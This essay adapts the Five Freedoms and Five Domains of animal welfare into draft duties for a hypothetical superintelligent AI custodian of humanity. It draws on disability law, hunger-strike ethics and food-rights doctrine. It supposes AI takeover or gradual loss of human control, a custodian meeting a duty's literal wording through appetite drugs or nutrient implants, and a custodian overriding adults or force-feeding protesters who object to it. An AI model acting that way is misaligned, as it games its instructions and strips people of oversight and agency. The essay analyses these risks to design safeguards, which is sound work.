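# The Five Freedoms and Five Domains of animal welfare, rewritten as duties a superintelligent custodian would owe humans

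## The two animal welfare lists and the idea of an AI custodian

The Five Freedoms and the Five Domains are the two best-known frameworks for judging how well people treat the animals in their care. Under the Five Freedoms, a short British list from 1979, a keeper should spare a farm animal such things as hunger, pain and fear, and leave it free to behave normally. The Five Domains are a more detailed scheme from 1994, in which an assessor examines an animal's food, surroundings, health and behaviour to work out how it probably feels.

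Both frameworks deal with a lopsided relationship. The keeper decides what the animal eats, where it sleeps, which other animals it meets and whether a vet sees it, and the animal can do little about any of this. People have mostly thought about this relationship as keepers, but a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could put them in the animal's position. A custodian here means a superintelligence that controls the conditions of human life and wants to treat humans well. The animal welfare lists are among the few worked-out accounts of what a well-meaning keeper owes to beings less capable than itself, so they are a reasonable place to start drafting a custodian's duties. They may be inadequate as a final version because they were written for animals such as cows and hens. Humans, unlike hens, can read the list, turn down an item on it or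 argue that the keeper should not be in charge.

### From the Brambell report to the Five Freedoms

The Freedoms began with an argument about factory farming. In 1964 the British campaigner Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, an attack on intensive livestock farms. The public alarm led the government to appoint a committee under the zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell, which reported in 1965. Until then British law had mostly dealt with "wanton" suffering, which brings people no benefit. According to Lawrence and Vigors (2020), in *Farm animal welfare*, the committee widened the idea of suffering to include frustrated "behavioural urges", even where the practices responsible made food production more efficient. On the committee's view, one can object to keeping a sow in a narrow crate even if she is in no pain, because the crate stops her doing things she is strongly driven to do.

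Brambell also rejected the common claim that an animal that keeps growing or laying eggs cannot be suffering. In *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* (1967), he remarked that people who have gained weight while enduring inactivity and restraint would hardly take the weight as a measure of their contentment.

In its best-known request, the committee asked only that an animal have enough room "to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs" (paragraph 37 of the report, quoted in *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals*). Those five movements were the original five freedoms, and all of them are about space.

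The veterinary scientist John Webster joined the government's farm animal advisory body in 1979 and thought the five movements left out most welfare problems. He recalls in *Animal Welfare* (Webster, 2016) that he proposed a broader set, and the newly founded Farm Animal Welfare Council issued its version in a press statement that December. *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society* (Dalmau, 2025) summarizes the 1979 text: freedom from hunger, thirst or malnutrition; appropriate comfort and shelter; prevention or rapid treatment of injury and disease; freedom from fear; and freedom to display "most normal patterns of behavior". Later versions left out the word "most".

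Webster traces the phrase to Franklin Roosevelt's 1941 address to Congress, which named four freedoms: of speech, of worship, from want and from fear. The farm list has obvious counterparts to the freedoms from want and fear but none to the freedoms of speech and worship, whose omission needed no defense in the case of cattle.

The wording in general use dates from the Farm Animal Welfare Council's *Report on Priorities for Animal Welfare Research and Development* (1993), which listed each freedom with a practical measure for securing it. These measures are called the Five Provisions.

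| Freedom | Provision |
|---|---|
| from thirst, hunger and malnutrition | Ready access to fresh water and a diet to maintain full health and vigour |
| from discomfort | An appropriate environment, including shelter and a comfortable resting area |
| from pain, injury or disease | Prevention or rapid diagnosis and treatment |
| to express normal behaviour | Sufficient space, proper facilities and company of the animal's own kind |
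| from fear and distress | Conditions and treatment which avoid mental suffering |

Later versions of the Five Freedoms differ in wording, which can change the duties. Webster's own 2016 version swaps two provisions of the 1993 text, attaching space and company to the freedom from fear and the avoidance of mental suffering to normal behaviour. RSPCA Australia's *What are the Five Freedoms of animal welfare?* has "prevention through rapid diagnosis and treatment", which makes prevention a result of prompt treatment, whereas the council had listed it as a separate measure.

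The council called the Freedoms "ideal states rather than standards for acceptable welfare" and expected farmers to make compromises within the limits of an efficient livestock industry. Its list of what keepers should practise runs from responsible planning and skilled stockmanship to considerate transport and, finally, humane slaughter, so the Freedoms never included freedom from being killed. Farmers compromise on welfare because farm animals have to pay their way. A custodian that looked after humans for their own sake could not give that reason for falling short, though it might have others, such as scarce resources or conflicts between one person's welfare and another's.

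The list spread anyway. Lawrence and Vigors call it the most widely used animal welfare framework in the world and see its influence in the British Animal Welfare Act of 2006. The Act requires keepers to meet an animal's needs for a suitable environment and diet, for normal behaviour, for housing with or apart from other animals, and for protection from pain, injury, suffering and disease.

### How the Five Domains work

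David Mellor, an animal welfare scientist at Massey University in New Zealand, and C. S. W. Reid published the Five Domains in 1994 as a way to judge how research, teaching and testing affect animals. Earlier assessments had usually considered only the procedure, not the animal's wider circumstances. In 1997, New Zealand required its animal ethics committees to use the model in their assessments. Later revisions extended it to farms, zoos, wildlife and pets.

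*The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current form of the Five Domains. Assessors gather evidence in four domains: nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions. The fifth, mental state, has no measurements of its own, so assessors infer it from how each finding in the other four is likely to feel to the animal. These feelings are called affects, and they can be unpleasant, like hunger and fear, or pleasant, like comfort and interest.

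Welfare evidence needs several headings because checking only a stabled horse's diet, for example, can miss its frustration. Its concentrated feed may supply every nutrient it requires, so an assessor finds no deficiency under nutrition. But horses have a drive to graze for much of the day, and a horse that finishes its ration quickly cannot satisfy it. The assessor records the restricted grazing under behavioural interactions and, if the horse's behaviour supports this, infers frustration in the fifth domain.

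Mellor and colleagues limit such inferences in two ways. They treat a hazard, such as a damaging structure in a pen, as only a risk until the animal shows signs of harm, and they give no credit for an opportunity to do something rewarding until the animal uses it. They also assign qualitative grades and decline to combine them into one measure of quality of life, because no one can say how much a given pleasure weighs against a given pain.

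The model sorts unpleasant affects by where they come from, and much of the later argument about the Freedoms depends on this sorting. *Survival-critical affects*, which include breathlessness, thirst, hunger, nausea, weakness and about thirty kinds of pain, begin inside the body. When the body goes out of balance, receptors signal the brain, which produces a feeling specific to the problem, and that feeling drives the animal to correct it. A thirsty animal has little choice but to look for water. The drive gets stronger as the thirst gets worse, and both subside once the animal has drunk enough.

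*Situation-related affects* reflect how the animal perceives its circumstances. They include boredom, loneliness, frustration, helplessness, anxiety and fear, which are most likely where life is barren, cramped, isolated or threatening. Their pleasant opposites arise when an animal can explore, play, bond and otherwise act by choice. Mellor and colleagues call this voluntary, goal-directed action agency. Situation-related affects can occur alongside the other kind. For example, a tired racehorse under the whip feels pain, and may also feel helpless because it cannot get away from the jockey.

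The 2020 revision also gave more attention to the keeper's effect on the animal, which earlier versions had mentioned only briefly. The behavioural interactions domain now covers an animal's dealings with its surroundings, other animals and people, so an assessor has to consider whether the handler's presence frightens or calms the animal.

*Updating the Five Provisions* (Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, 2026) counts at least 56 organisations and companies that have adopted the Domains. It warns that many of them use the domain headings to organise what they provide and never infer what the animal feels. The paper therefore separates care, which the keeper supplies, from welfare, which the animal experiences as a result. Good care is necessary for good welfare but does not guarantee it.

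### What Mellor objected to and how Webster replied

In March 2016, Mellor argued in *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* that the Freedoms had fallen behind the science. One objection is that they promise something impossible. Thirst makes an animal drink and pain makes it pull away from whatever is injuring it, so an animal that felt neither would soon die. Mellor concluded that a keeper can neutralise such feelings for a while but never eliminate them, and should aim to hold them at a level the animal tolerates easily and still acts on.

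Mellor grants that "freedom from" originally meant "as free as possible from". But the list has appeared hundreds of times in short form without that caveat, and people can easily read "freedom" as total absence, or even as a right like those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Keepers could then face blame for failing to do the impossible. Neither Mellor nor the council's 1993 report treats the Freedoms as guarantees, but they differ somewhat on the original intention. Mellor writes that the Freedoms were never meant as ideal or unattainable states, whereas the report explicitly describes them as ideal states.

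Fear is harder to classify than hunger or pain. In March, and again in the 2020 model, Mellor groups it with the situation-related affects, which better surroundings can often replace with pleasant ones. But in a shorter paper from September, *Moving beyond the “Five Freedoms” by Updating the “Five Provisions”*, Mellor (2016) lists fear with breathlessness and nausea as something that can be reduced but never eliminated. Both views make sense, because a safe pen can remove most occasions for fear, but an animal that had lost the capacity for it would not run from a real danger. Anyone writing a duty about fear has to say whether it concerns the occasions for fear or the capacity to feel it.

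The other charge is that a list of harms to avoid leaves out what makes a life good. Relieving hunger returns an animal to neutral. The relief may be pleasant, but it does not last, and an animal at neutral on every count could still have nothing to do all day. Mellor counts 18 unpleasant affects relevant to mammals and birds, while the Freedoms name six. "Distress" might cover many of the missing ones, including loneliness and boredom, but the term is too vague for a keeper to know what to fix. The animal also needs chances for comfort, pleasure, interest, confidence and a sense of control. Removing harms still matters, because an animal in serious pain or short of breath will not use these chances.

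This criticism is the more damaging one, because a drafter can fix the promise of total freedom by writing "as free as possible from", but no similar insertion can supply the positive experiences that a good life also needs. The freedom to express normal behaviour does point towards them, as Mellor acknowledges. But *Fish welfare in a changing world*, a review, reports that people widely took even that freedom to mean an absence of frustration. It also reports the complaint that the Freedoms portray captive animals as passive.

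Webster conceded much in his May 2016 reply. He agreed that the Freedoms do not cover positive welfare or capture current biology, but said they were never meant to capture it. They were "a memorable set of signposts to right action" for people who are not scientists. He likened writing longer lists to "inflating the Ten Commandments into the Book of Leviticus", and argued that adding more examples makes it more likely that something will be left out. He also thought the Freedoms describe an animal at a single moment and so miss damage that builds up over years, as in a worn-out dairy cow. Because "normal behaviour" is hard to define, he now preferred "Freedom of Choice", though he said animals, like children, should not be free to eat themselves to death.

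By September Mellor had accepted the point about non-specialists and offered a replacement that was nearly as short. It drops the word "freedom", keeps the Provisions and gives each one an aim. For food and water, the aim is to "minimise thirst and hunger and enable eating to be a pleasurable experience". Littlewood and her colleagues revised that scheme in 2026, renaming "Appropriate Behaviour" as "Appropriate Choices". They cite Webster's turn to freedom of choice as independent support for the change.

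Webster's defence depends on who has to use the list, and that changes when the keeper is a superintelligence. A stockman needs something easy to remember, but a superintelligent custodian could work with as many affects as anyone cared to distinguish. The people in its care would be the ones who needed a short, plain text, to check whether it was keeping its word.

One passage in Webster's reply already puts humans in the animals' position. He distrusts the phrase "a life worth living" because the keeper makes that judgement without the animal's input. A teenager or a family under colonial rule, faced with such paternalism, might fairly protest, "What right have you to tell me how I feel?"

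### Humans in the animals' place

The idea that machines might keep people as pets is at least half a century old. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, an early mobile robot. It quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that if computers took control, humans might never get it back and would depend on the machines to let them survive: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky later said that the article had misquoted him on another point, so this quotation may not be exact. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has since argued that people should not want to be the pets of even a kind AI.

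Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed a friendlier version of the idea in August 2025. CNN reported that Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restraint. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore argued that developers should build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would still care about people once it was smarter than them. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

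The objections came quickly. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the matter and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Li objected to the role humans have in Hinton's picture, so her objection would apply even if someone solved the engineering problems.

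The analogy has its own weaknesses. A baby has only limited control over its mother. Its crying brings her to the cot, but it does not decide where the family lives or what the house rules are. Babies also grow up, and a good mother works towards the day when her child can do without her. An instinct to protect would not by itself lead a custodian to do the same. Permanent custody of adults looks more like keeping animals than like motherhood, which is why the animal welfare lists are relevant.

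Custody is a scenario that AI developers do not declare as their aim. But Minsky was talking about what might happen after people had already lost control, and they could also hand it over gradually, by letting capable systems run one service after another, without anyone choosing the result.

If a superintelligent AI did become humanity's custodian, a principle from Brambell's committee would apply. The committee's 1965 report held that where a creature is "wholly and continuously under control", those in control bear total responsibility for it. The committee wrote "total human responsibility" because it was considering only human keepers, but its reasoning depends on control and would apply to any keeper capable of having duties.

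Tait (2024), in *Lions and Tigers and AI, Oh My*, applies the Freedoms in the opposite direction, with the AI as the party in need of care. Tait argues that animals receive legal protection because they can feel pleasure and pain, and that a conscious AI could feel them too and would therefore deserve the same protection. The proposal is for a future system, since no current one is known to be conscious. In Tait's version, hunger and thirst become resource deprivation, and injury and disease become malfunction and systemic degradation. Discomfort becomes discomfort and harm, which includes stress on a robot's body or on the servers that run a program. Fear and distress stay the same. The freedom to express normal behaviour, the only "freedom to" on the farm list, becomes a freedom from constraints on inherent functions.

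Tait remarks that a version of the Freedoms in neutral terms would apply to humans as much as to anything else, but does not develop the idea. No published work appears to have adapted the whole list for humans kept by an AI. Changing the nouns would not be enough. Tait considers it an advantage that the AI version protects welfare without settling whether an AI is a legal person with civil rights. Humans are already legal persons, so a custodian could meet every item on the list and still deprive them of rights that farm animals never had.

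## How to rewrite a duty for humans and test it

Replacing "animal" with "human" and "keeper" with "custodian" is the easy part of rewriting a duty. After the swap, the farm council's provision on comfort requires the custodian to give every human an appropriate environment with a comfortable place to rest. The new wording leaves open whether people have to use the resting place and who decides what is "appropriate", even though it sounds harmless. On a farm, the farmer and the inspector settle these questions without input from the cow.

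### What form the duty takes

A drafter can rewrite the duty to provide a comfortable resting place as three different promises. The custodian could guarantee a state in which every person rests in comfort. It could offer an opportunity, so that anyone who wants a comfortable bed can have one. Or it could limit its own conduct by never taking away a person's bed or waking anyone without permission.

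A guarantee is the riskiest kind of duty, even though it sounds the most generous. A custodian that must secure a result has a reason to intervene whenever people get in the way. An opportunity leaves the result to the person, but the person must be able to use it. A bed upstairs is no use to someone who cannot climb stairs. Limits on what the custodian may do are the easiest to check, but they don't require it to provide anything, so it could respect everybody's bed and still leave a man without one out in the rain.

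The Freedoms mostly name states, such as freedom from discomfort. Mellor's September 2016 replacement shifts partly towards opportunities. Under its fifth provision, keepers should provide "safe, congenial and species-appropriate opportunities to have pleasurable experiences". The animal frameworks contain few limits on the keeper, and a list for humans will need many more.

### Four questions and four verdicts

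The drafter then asks four questions about the wording. Can the custodian fulfil the duty? May a person refuse it? What is the easiest way to satisfy its literal wording? Who judges whether the custodian has fulfilled it?

No custodian could ensure that everyone rests in comfort at all times, because discomfort makes sleepers turn over before pressure damages their skin. A duty can also be impossible to fulfil because people's claims conflict, as when one household's party keeps another awake. A custodian could keep a promise that everyone can get a comfortable bed, provided it has the materials to make enough of them.

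That promise also lets people refuse. A camper may sleep on the ground, and a mother may sit up all night with a sick child. If the duty were that each person sleeps eight hours in comfort, the custodian would have to make the mother sleep. Refusal gets more complicated when people share what the custodian provides. One resident cannot refuse street lighting while the neighbours keep it, so the wording has to include a way for the residents to decide together.

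The drafter tests a duty by looking for the easiest act that would satisfy its wording, whether or not anyone intends that act. If the custodian must ensure that nobody complains of a bad night, it could supply better beds, but it could also give people a drug that makes them forget the night. Similarly, a drug that removes hunger could satisfy a duty to prevent it. A draft passes when the easiest way to obey it is something people would have accepted anyway. If the duty instead lets sleepers exchange their beds as often as they like, the easiest way to obey it is probably to supply good ones.

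"A bed that the custodian considers adequate" fails the question about who judges, because the custodian would be judging its own work. The sleeper can judge comfort, but can't tell by lying on a mattress whether it gives off a slow poison. To detect that, people would need testers and instruments that the custodian does not control. Farm inspection works partly because the inspector is about as clever as the farmer, but no human inspector would be as clever as a superintelligence.

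The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When a drafter gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over as it stands | The animal wording passes all four questions | Brambell's room to turn round, lie down and stretch the limbs |
| Carries over if reworded | The purpose is sound and better wording removes the fault | A comfortable resting area, once people may refuse it and judge it |
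| Incoherent for people | No rewording gives the duty a definite content | "Species-appropriate" surroundings, for a species that lives in deserts, in cities and on ice |
| Dangerous for people | A custodian that faithfully pursued the purpose would still do harm | Stopping people from eating themselves to death |

Brambell's movements do well on these questions because they are so crude. Anyone with a tape measure can check whether a room allows them, and the duty doesn't stop a caver from crawling into a narrow tunnel. But many prison cells also allow them, so a duty can pass every question and still cover only a small part of what people need. Webster's limit on freedom of choice is the dangerous example. A farmer can enforce it by locking the feed store, but a custodian would have to supervise adults' meals to enforce it on them.

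### What the animal lists take for granted

The animal lists can omit most of these questions because a cow can balk at a gate but cannot consent to a treatment or object to it in words. Neither list therefore has a step at which the keeper asks and waits for an answer. People can answer, but they also bluff, change their minds and disagree with their neighbours, so a custodian needs a rule for dealing with that.

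The lists also depend on knowing what a normal life is for the species. Scientists can watch what hens do when they have space and litter, and use this as a guide to what hens need. A custodian could not learn from similar observation whether a person ought to live as a monk or a sailor.

The council also took captivity for granted, advising on how to keep cattle but not on whether to keep them. A list of duties for a custodian of humans could make custody look legitimate when nobody has agreed to it, so the text should state that holding the custodian to its duties does not mean accepting its rule.

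Finally, the keeper has limited power and money. Mellor admits that keepers can't realistically provide every opportunity for a good life at once, and asks them for whatever improvements are feasible. Human carers face the same limits. *Freedom isn't free* (Birchley and Finnerty, 2026) draws on interviews and group discussions with patients, relatives, health professionals and lawyers about decisions made for adults who cannot decide for themselves. One lawyer described clients who had spent decades in hospital, sometimes because no community provider would take them but more often for lack of money.

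Scarcity explains many failures of care, but it also protects people from being controlled. A care home that cannot afford a second night nurse also cannot afford to watch a resident all night. A superintelligent custodian would have less excuse for neglect, and would face fewer practical obstacles if it tried to control people.

As the keeper gains power, it becomes more important to ask what the easiest way to satisfy a duty's wording would be. A farmer who has to keep hens calm has only a few methods, and most of them, such as gentler handling, are roughly what the rule's author had in mind. Each new ability adds methods that satisfy the wording, and the easiest method may then be one the author would have rejected. Greater ability also makes good methods easier, so the outcome need not get worse. But the author tested the wording only against known methods, which make up a shrinking share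 of what the keeper can do.

Even a custodian that wants to treat humans well needs such precautions, because it could be wrong about what good treatment is. It could sincerely believe that a drugged sleeper is well cared for, and people would then need a text that plainly ruled the drug out.

### Conitzer's ants

Precise wording may not be enough, even for a custodian that tries to follow it faithfully. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, assumes that people can get a superintelligent AI to do what they ask, and considers what they could sensibly ask for. Such an AI would have options that humans have never imagined, and human concepts may fit those options badly. Humans can't give examples of options they can't imagine, so Conitzer imagines ants giving instructions to humans.

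The argument uses invented memoirs by obedient humans. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them beside ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain the farms to them afterwards. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

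In a later memoir, the Ant Hill is a sacred concept that humans may protect but not alter. Humans build laboratories on Mars and expand through the galaxy to defend the ants, but the ants stay on Earth because life in space would require a modified hill. The last memoir is by an engineer who works on near-light-speed spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would probably want these ships if they understood what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood all this would have to be different from actual ants. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

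Every form of duty can go wrong in one of these ways. A duty to produce a result can lead to anteater farms, and a strict limit on methods can rule out the antifungal. If the duty is to provide whatever people would want on reflection, the custodian becomes the council. So a list that the weaker party writes will be incomplete, no matter how many items it adds.

Such a list can still cover needs that its writers understand, such as water and sleep. It can also set a default for unfamiliar options, such as barring the custodian from doing anything new to people until it has explained the plan and they have agreed. The fungus case shows that this default could harm people if they can't understand the explanation and the threat is real.

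The ant analogy may exaggerate the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would be only somewhat ahead of humans, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, and notes that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its development. But however wide the gap is, humans, unlike ants, can ask what a proposal means and change the list if the answer alarms them, which is a good reason to include an amendment procedure from the start.

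### Best interests or will and preferences

Conitzer measures success by what the ants would want in their own terms, not by what humans think is good for ants. Lawmakers have had to choose between the same two standards for human care. Under *best interests*, the decision-maker does what they judge to be good for the person. Under *will and preferences*, they do what the person wants, or what the evidence suggests the person would want.

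The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and exercise them, for instance by signing a contract or refusing an operation. *General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, interprets this to mean that poor decision-making skills never justify taking legal capacity away.

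For adults, the committee therefore replaced best interests with will and preferences. Supporters may explain the options and help with communication, but the person decides, can dismiss a supporter at any time, and has a right "to take risks and make mistakes". Outsiders must have a way to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. If nobody can establish those wishes after significant efforts, the decision should follow the "best interpretation" of them. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, notes that the committee gave little guidance on this phrase, and warns against assuming that "best" means "most accurate". Conitzer's ant council has much the same problem.

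The committee also corrected its own wording. It wants governments to abolish "substitute decision-making", which the 2014 text of *General comment No. 1* defined by three features: the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker, *and* the decision-maker follows the person's best interests. The committee's 2018 correction changed "and" to "or", so the definition now covers a guardian whom a court imposes but who must follow the person's own wishes.

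Clinicians objected strongly to the whole approach. The World Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2017) calls the committee's interpretation "potentially extremely harmful" to disabled people. Swindlers can take the savings of people with dementia, delirious patients may refuse life-saving treatment, and severely depressed people may intend to kill themselves. The association would let others decide in such cases, with hearings, lawyers, appeals and regular reviews. Appelbaum's *Protecting the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (2016) adds that families could not stop a relative in a manic episode from spending a lifetime's savings. But Appelbaum, a psychiatrist, concedes that the committee is probably right about what the treaty's drafters intended.

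Some states had stated their position when they ratified the treaty, in declarations published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Australia's declaration accepts decisions on a person's behalf "only where such arrangements are necessary, as a last resort and subject to safeguards". Canada reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making, and the committee's *Concluding observations on the combined second and third periodic reports of Canada* (2025) still asked it to withdraw the reservation. *Mental capacity* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reports that English and German courts and the European Court of Human Rights have also declined to follow the committee. These courts still ask whether a person is able to make a particular decision.

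Disabled people and psychiatric patients also disagree with one another. Ruck Keene and colleagues cite Anne Plumb, who identifies as a survivor of the mental health system and rejects the premise that everyone can always express their wishes with support. On the other side, ENUSP (2019), a European network of users and survivors of psychiatry, protested when Appelbaum suggested in an editorial that governments ignore the treaty where it conflicts with common sense. *Promoting human rights in mental healthcare* (Stavert and Szmukler, 2023) gives a reason to distrust the existing system: rates of involuntary hospital admission vary 20-fold across Western Europe. Differences in illness are unlikely to explain that much variation, so local law and habit probably help determine who loses the right to refuse.

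One of the committee's arguments is that assessors cannot see accurately into another person's mind. A superintelligent custodian perhaps could, which would weaken that argument. But Ruck Keene and colleagues reply that capacity tests never depended on mind-reading, because society has to decide how much a person needs to understand. In one case, the UK Supreme Court considered whether a man had the capacity to engage in sexual relations. Experts could say that he did not understand that a partner must consent, but the judges had to decide whether the law required him to understand this. More accurate assessment would not have settled that question. If a custodian required people to understand as much as it does, it would find every human adult incapable.

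The custodian could then treat adults as the law treats children. The United Nations' 1989 *Convention on the Rights of the Child* makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child describes this as a right, a principle and a rule of procedure. Article 12, as the Children's Commissioner for Wales sets it out, also gives children who can form their own views the right to express them, and adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. This arrangement is easier to defend for children because they grow out of it, whereas a superintelligence could listen to adults and overrule them for the rest of their lives.

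Birchley and Finnerty describe a middle position proposed by the Essex Autonomy Project. The law of England and Wales would keep the best-interests standard but presume that the decision should match the person's wishes, unless someone shows good reason to depart from them. That may work between humans, but it would be weak protection against a custodian that could produce a persuasive reason for almost anything.

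The disability committee's support for advance planning is more useful, because it answers part of the clinicians' objection. While well, a person can write that doctors should treat them during a delirium, and can choose what brings the instruction into force. A general clause for the custodian could build on this:

*The custodian follows each adult's decisions about that adult's own life, including instructions the person wrote in advance. It may decide for an adult only if independent human judges find that this person cannot make this decision now, by a standard that ordinary adults meet. It must then do what the evidence suggests the person would want.*

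A delirious patient without such instructions cannot wait for a hearing, so the clause would need a narrow exception for emergency treatments that human doctors have approved beforehand. Both animal lists assume a best-interests standard, which is dangerous for adults in a superintelligence's care. The standard can still apply to children if it is reworded so that human parents or guardians, not the custodian, decide what a child's best interests are.

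## Food, water and shelter

A duty to free people from hunger and thirst would be valuable even today, when no superintelligent custodian exists. In FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), five UN agencies estimate that 645 million people faced hunger in 2025 and that about 2.7 billion could not afford a healthy diet. UNICEF (2026) reports that 7.8 per cent of the world's population was hungry, down from 8.6 per cent in 2022. The decline is slow, and World Food Program USA's *UN report* cites a projection that 510 to 520 million people may still be hungry in 2030. A custodian that ended hunger would do a great deal of good, so a drafter who finds faults in the usual wording should fix them without weakening the duty.

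### Access to food and the absence of hunger

On a farm, providing ready access to food, as the council prescribes, is nearly the same as preventing hunger, because a hungry cow with good hay in front of her eats it. People sometimes go hungry on purpose even when they have food. During Ramadan, observant Muslims neither eat nor drink between dawn and sunset. Dieters put up with hunger to lose weight, and patients skip breakfast before an operation. A custodian that guaranteed the absence of hunger would have to stop all of them, while one that guaranteed access to food could leave them alone.

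The provision also needs revising. The council asks for "a diet to maintain full health and vigour", and the easiest way to supply that is a single, nutritionally complete paste. The nutrition domain of the Five Domains partly rules this out, because Mellor and colleagues count low variety as a fault even when the food is nutritious, as when a farmer feeds dairy cows from one batch of silage for months. But a varied menu can still consist of dishes that a Hindu or a vegan will not eat. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment 12* (1999), which interprets the right to food in international law, also requires food to be acceptable within a given culture.

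The rewritten duty should apply the words "to maintain full health" to the food the custodian must make available. If they applied to what people must eat, the custodian could take away a diabetic's cake.

The duty should not be about the feeling of hunger at all, because drugs can suppress appetite. Semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for weight loss, imitates a gut hormone that helps make people feel full. A much stronger drug of this kind could stop starving people from feeling hungry while they continued to waste away, and it would probably cost less than food. A drug that removed thirst would be worse, since people survive for only days without water.

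The word "malnutrition" in the farm text rules out simply drugging people so that they don't feel hunger, because they would still be malnourished. The Five Domains would rule it out too, because an assessor would notice the weight loss. But the custodian could add an implant that released nutrients into the blood, which would prevent both hunger and malnutrition without anyone eating. Mellor wants keepers to make eating a pleasure, which helps, though a custodian might do this by changing people's sense of taste instead of the cooking.

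Some people would welcome the drug or even the implant, so a ban would go too far. The custodian's duty should be to make food available, and a separate rule should bar it from altering anyone's appetite or taste without their consent.

### Hunger strikes

Fasting for religion or weight loss rarely puts a life at risk, but a hunger striker uses that risk to put pressure on an authority, often the one holding the striker prisoner. The main international guidance for doctors treating hunger strikers is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017).

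Under the declaration, the doctor first checks that the striker has the mental capacity to decide, is acting freely and understands what prolonged fasting does to the body. The doctor explains how to delay the damage, for instance by drinking more and taking the vitamin thiamine. Every day, the doctor asks, out of earshot of guards and other prisoners, whether the striker wants to continue and what should happen once the striker can no longer communicate. Nobody may force-feed a competent striker who refuses food, even to save the striker's life. The association considers feeding with threats, force or restraints to be inhuman and degrading treatment, whatever its purpose.

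Doctors may make exceptions when a hunger striker's wishes are in doubt. They may feed someone who has lost capacity and left no freely made refusal. In rare cases they may override a written refusal, for example because they think other prisoners extorted it. But if the striker recovers and resumes the fast, the association considers it ethical to let the striker die with dignity rather than keep repeating the treatment.

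People can die under this rule. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in the Maze prison in 1981, and the British government did not force-feed them. The original 1991 version of the World Medical Association's *Declaration on Hunger Strikers* acknowledged a conflict between respect for the sanctity of life and respect for the patient's autonomy. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017) contrasts the present ban on force-feeding with the position of the European Court of Human Rights, which has ruled that life-saving force-feeding is compatible with a state's duty to protect life. The court does set conditions, and in *Nevmerzhitsky v Ukraine* (2005) it found that Ukraine had tortured a prisoner by force-feeding him without showing that he medically needed it.

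The case for force-feeding is strongest in custody. A state that locks a man up takes over much of the work of keeping him alive, so it cannot treat his death as a purely private matter. Prison may also have distorted his judgement, through isolation or pressure from fellow strikers. The association itself says that hunger strikers rarely wish to die. If doctors keep him alive, he can still change his mind or resume his protest, perhaps by another method.

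These arguments are serious and may justify an exception in some human prisons, but they would allow a superintelligent custodian far too much. If custody weakens a person's right to refuse food, and the custodian has everyone in its custody, then everyone's right is weaker for life. The custodian would also usually be the target of the protest, so by feeding the striker it would end a complaint against itself, and it could sincerely describe this as care.

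Some of the declaration's safeguards also depend on having several independent doctors. A doctor who cannot in conscience let a striker starve must hand the case to a colleague who can, and prison doctors must put the patient ahead of the prison that employs them. Neither rule works if one custodian provides all the medical care, so human doctors outside its control would have to assess the striker. They would also have to handle most conversations with the striker, because the declaration forbids undue pressure to end a fast and a superintelligence might be able to talk almost anyone into eating.

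The custodian can respect a hunger strike without giving in to it. If a man refuses food until the custodian gives him his neighbour's house, the custodian can refuse the demand and keep offering him food. Severe anorexia is a harder case because the illness itself may be causing the refusal to eat. Independent human judges would have to decide whether the person is capable of making that decision, as they would for a refusal of medical treatment.

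### Who controls the supply

A custodian could gain power over people by delivering food to their doors, even if the food were excellent and came with no conditions. Suppose a town depends entirely on these daily deliveries, and its residents are about to vote on a proposal that the custodian favours. Even if the custodian threatens nobody, residents may feel pressure to vote for the proposal because they know who supplies their food.

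*General Comment 12* partly addresses this by defining the right to food as access at all times to adequate food "or means for its procurement". Those means may be land on which people can feed themselves, or an income and a working market. The committee explicitly rejects reducing the right to a minimum package of calories, proteins and other nutrients.

The committee then divides a state's obligations into steps. To *respect* the right, the state must not cut off food that people can already get. To *protect* it, the state must stop companies and individuals from cutting it off. To *fulfil* it, the state must first help people to secure their own livelihoods, and provide food directly only when they cannot feed themselves for reasons beyond their control. Food aid after a disaster should also, as far as possible, help its recipients return to feeding themselves. The committee adds that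 food should never be used to apply political or economic pressure, a rule it wrote with embargoes between states in mind.

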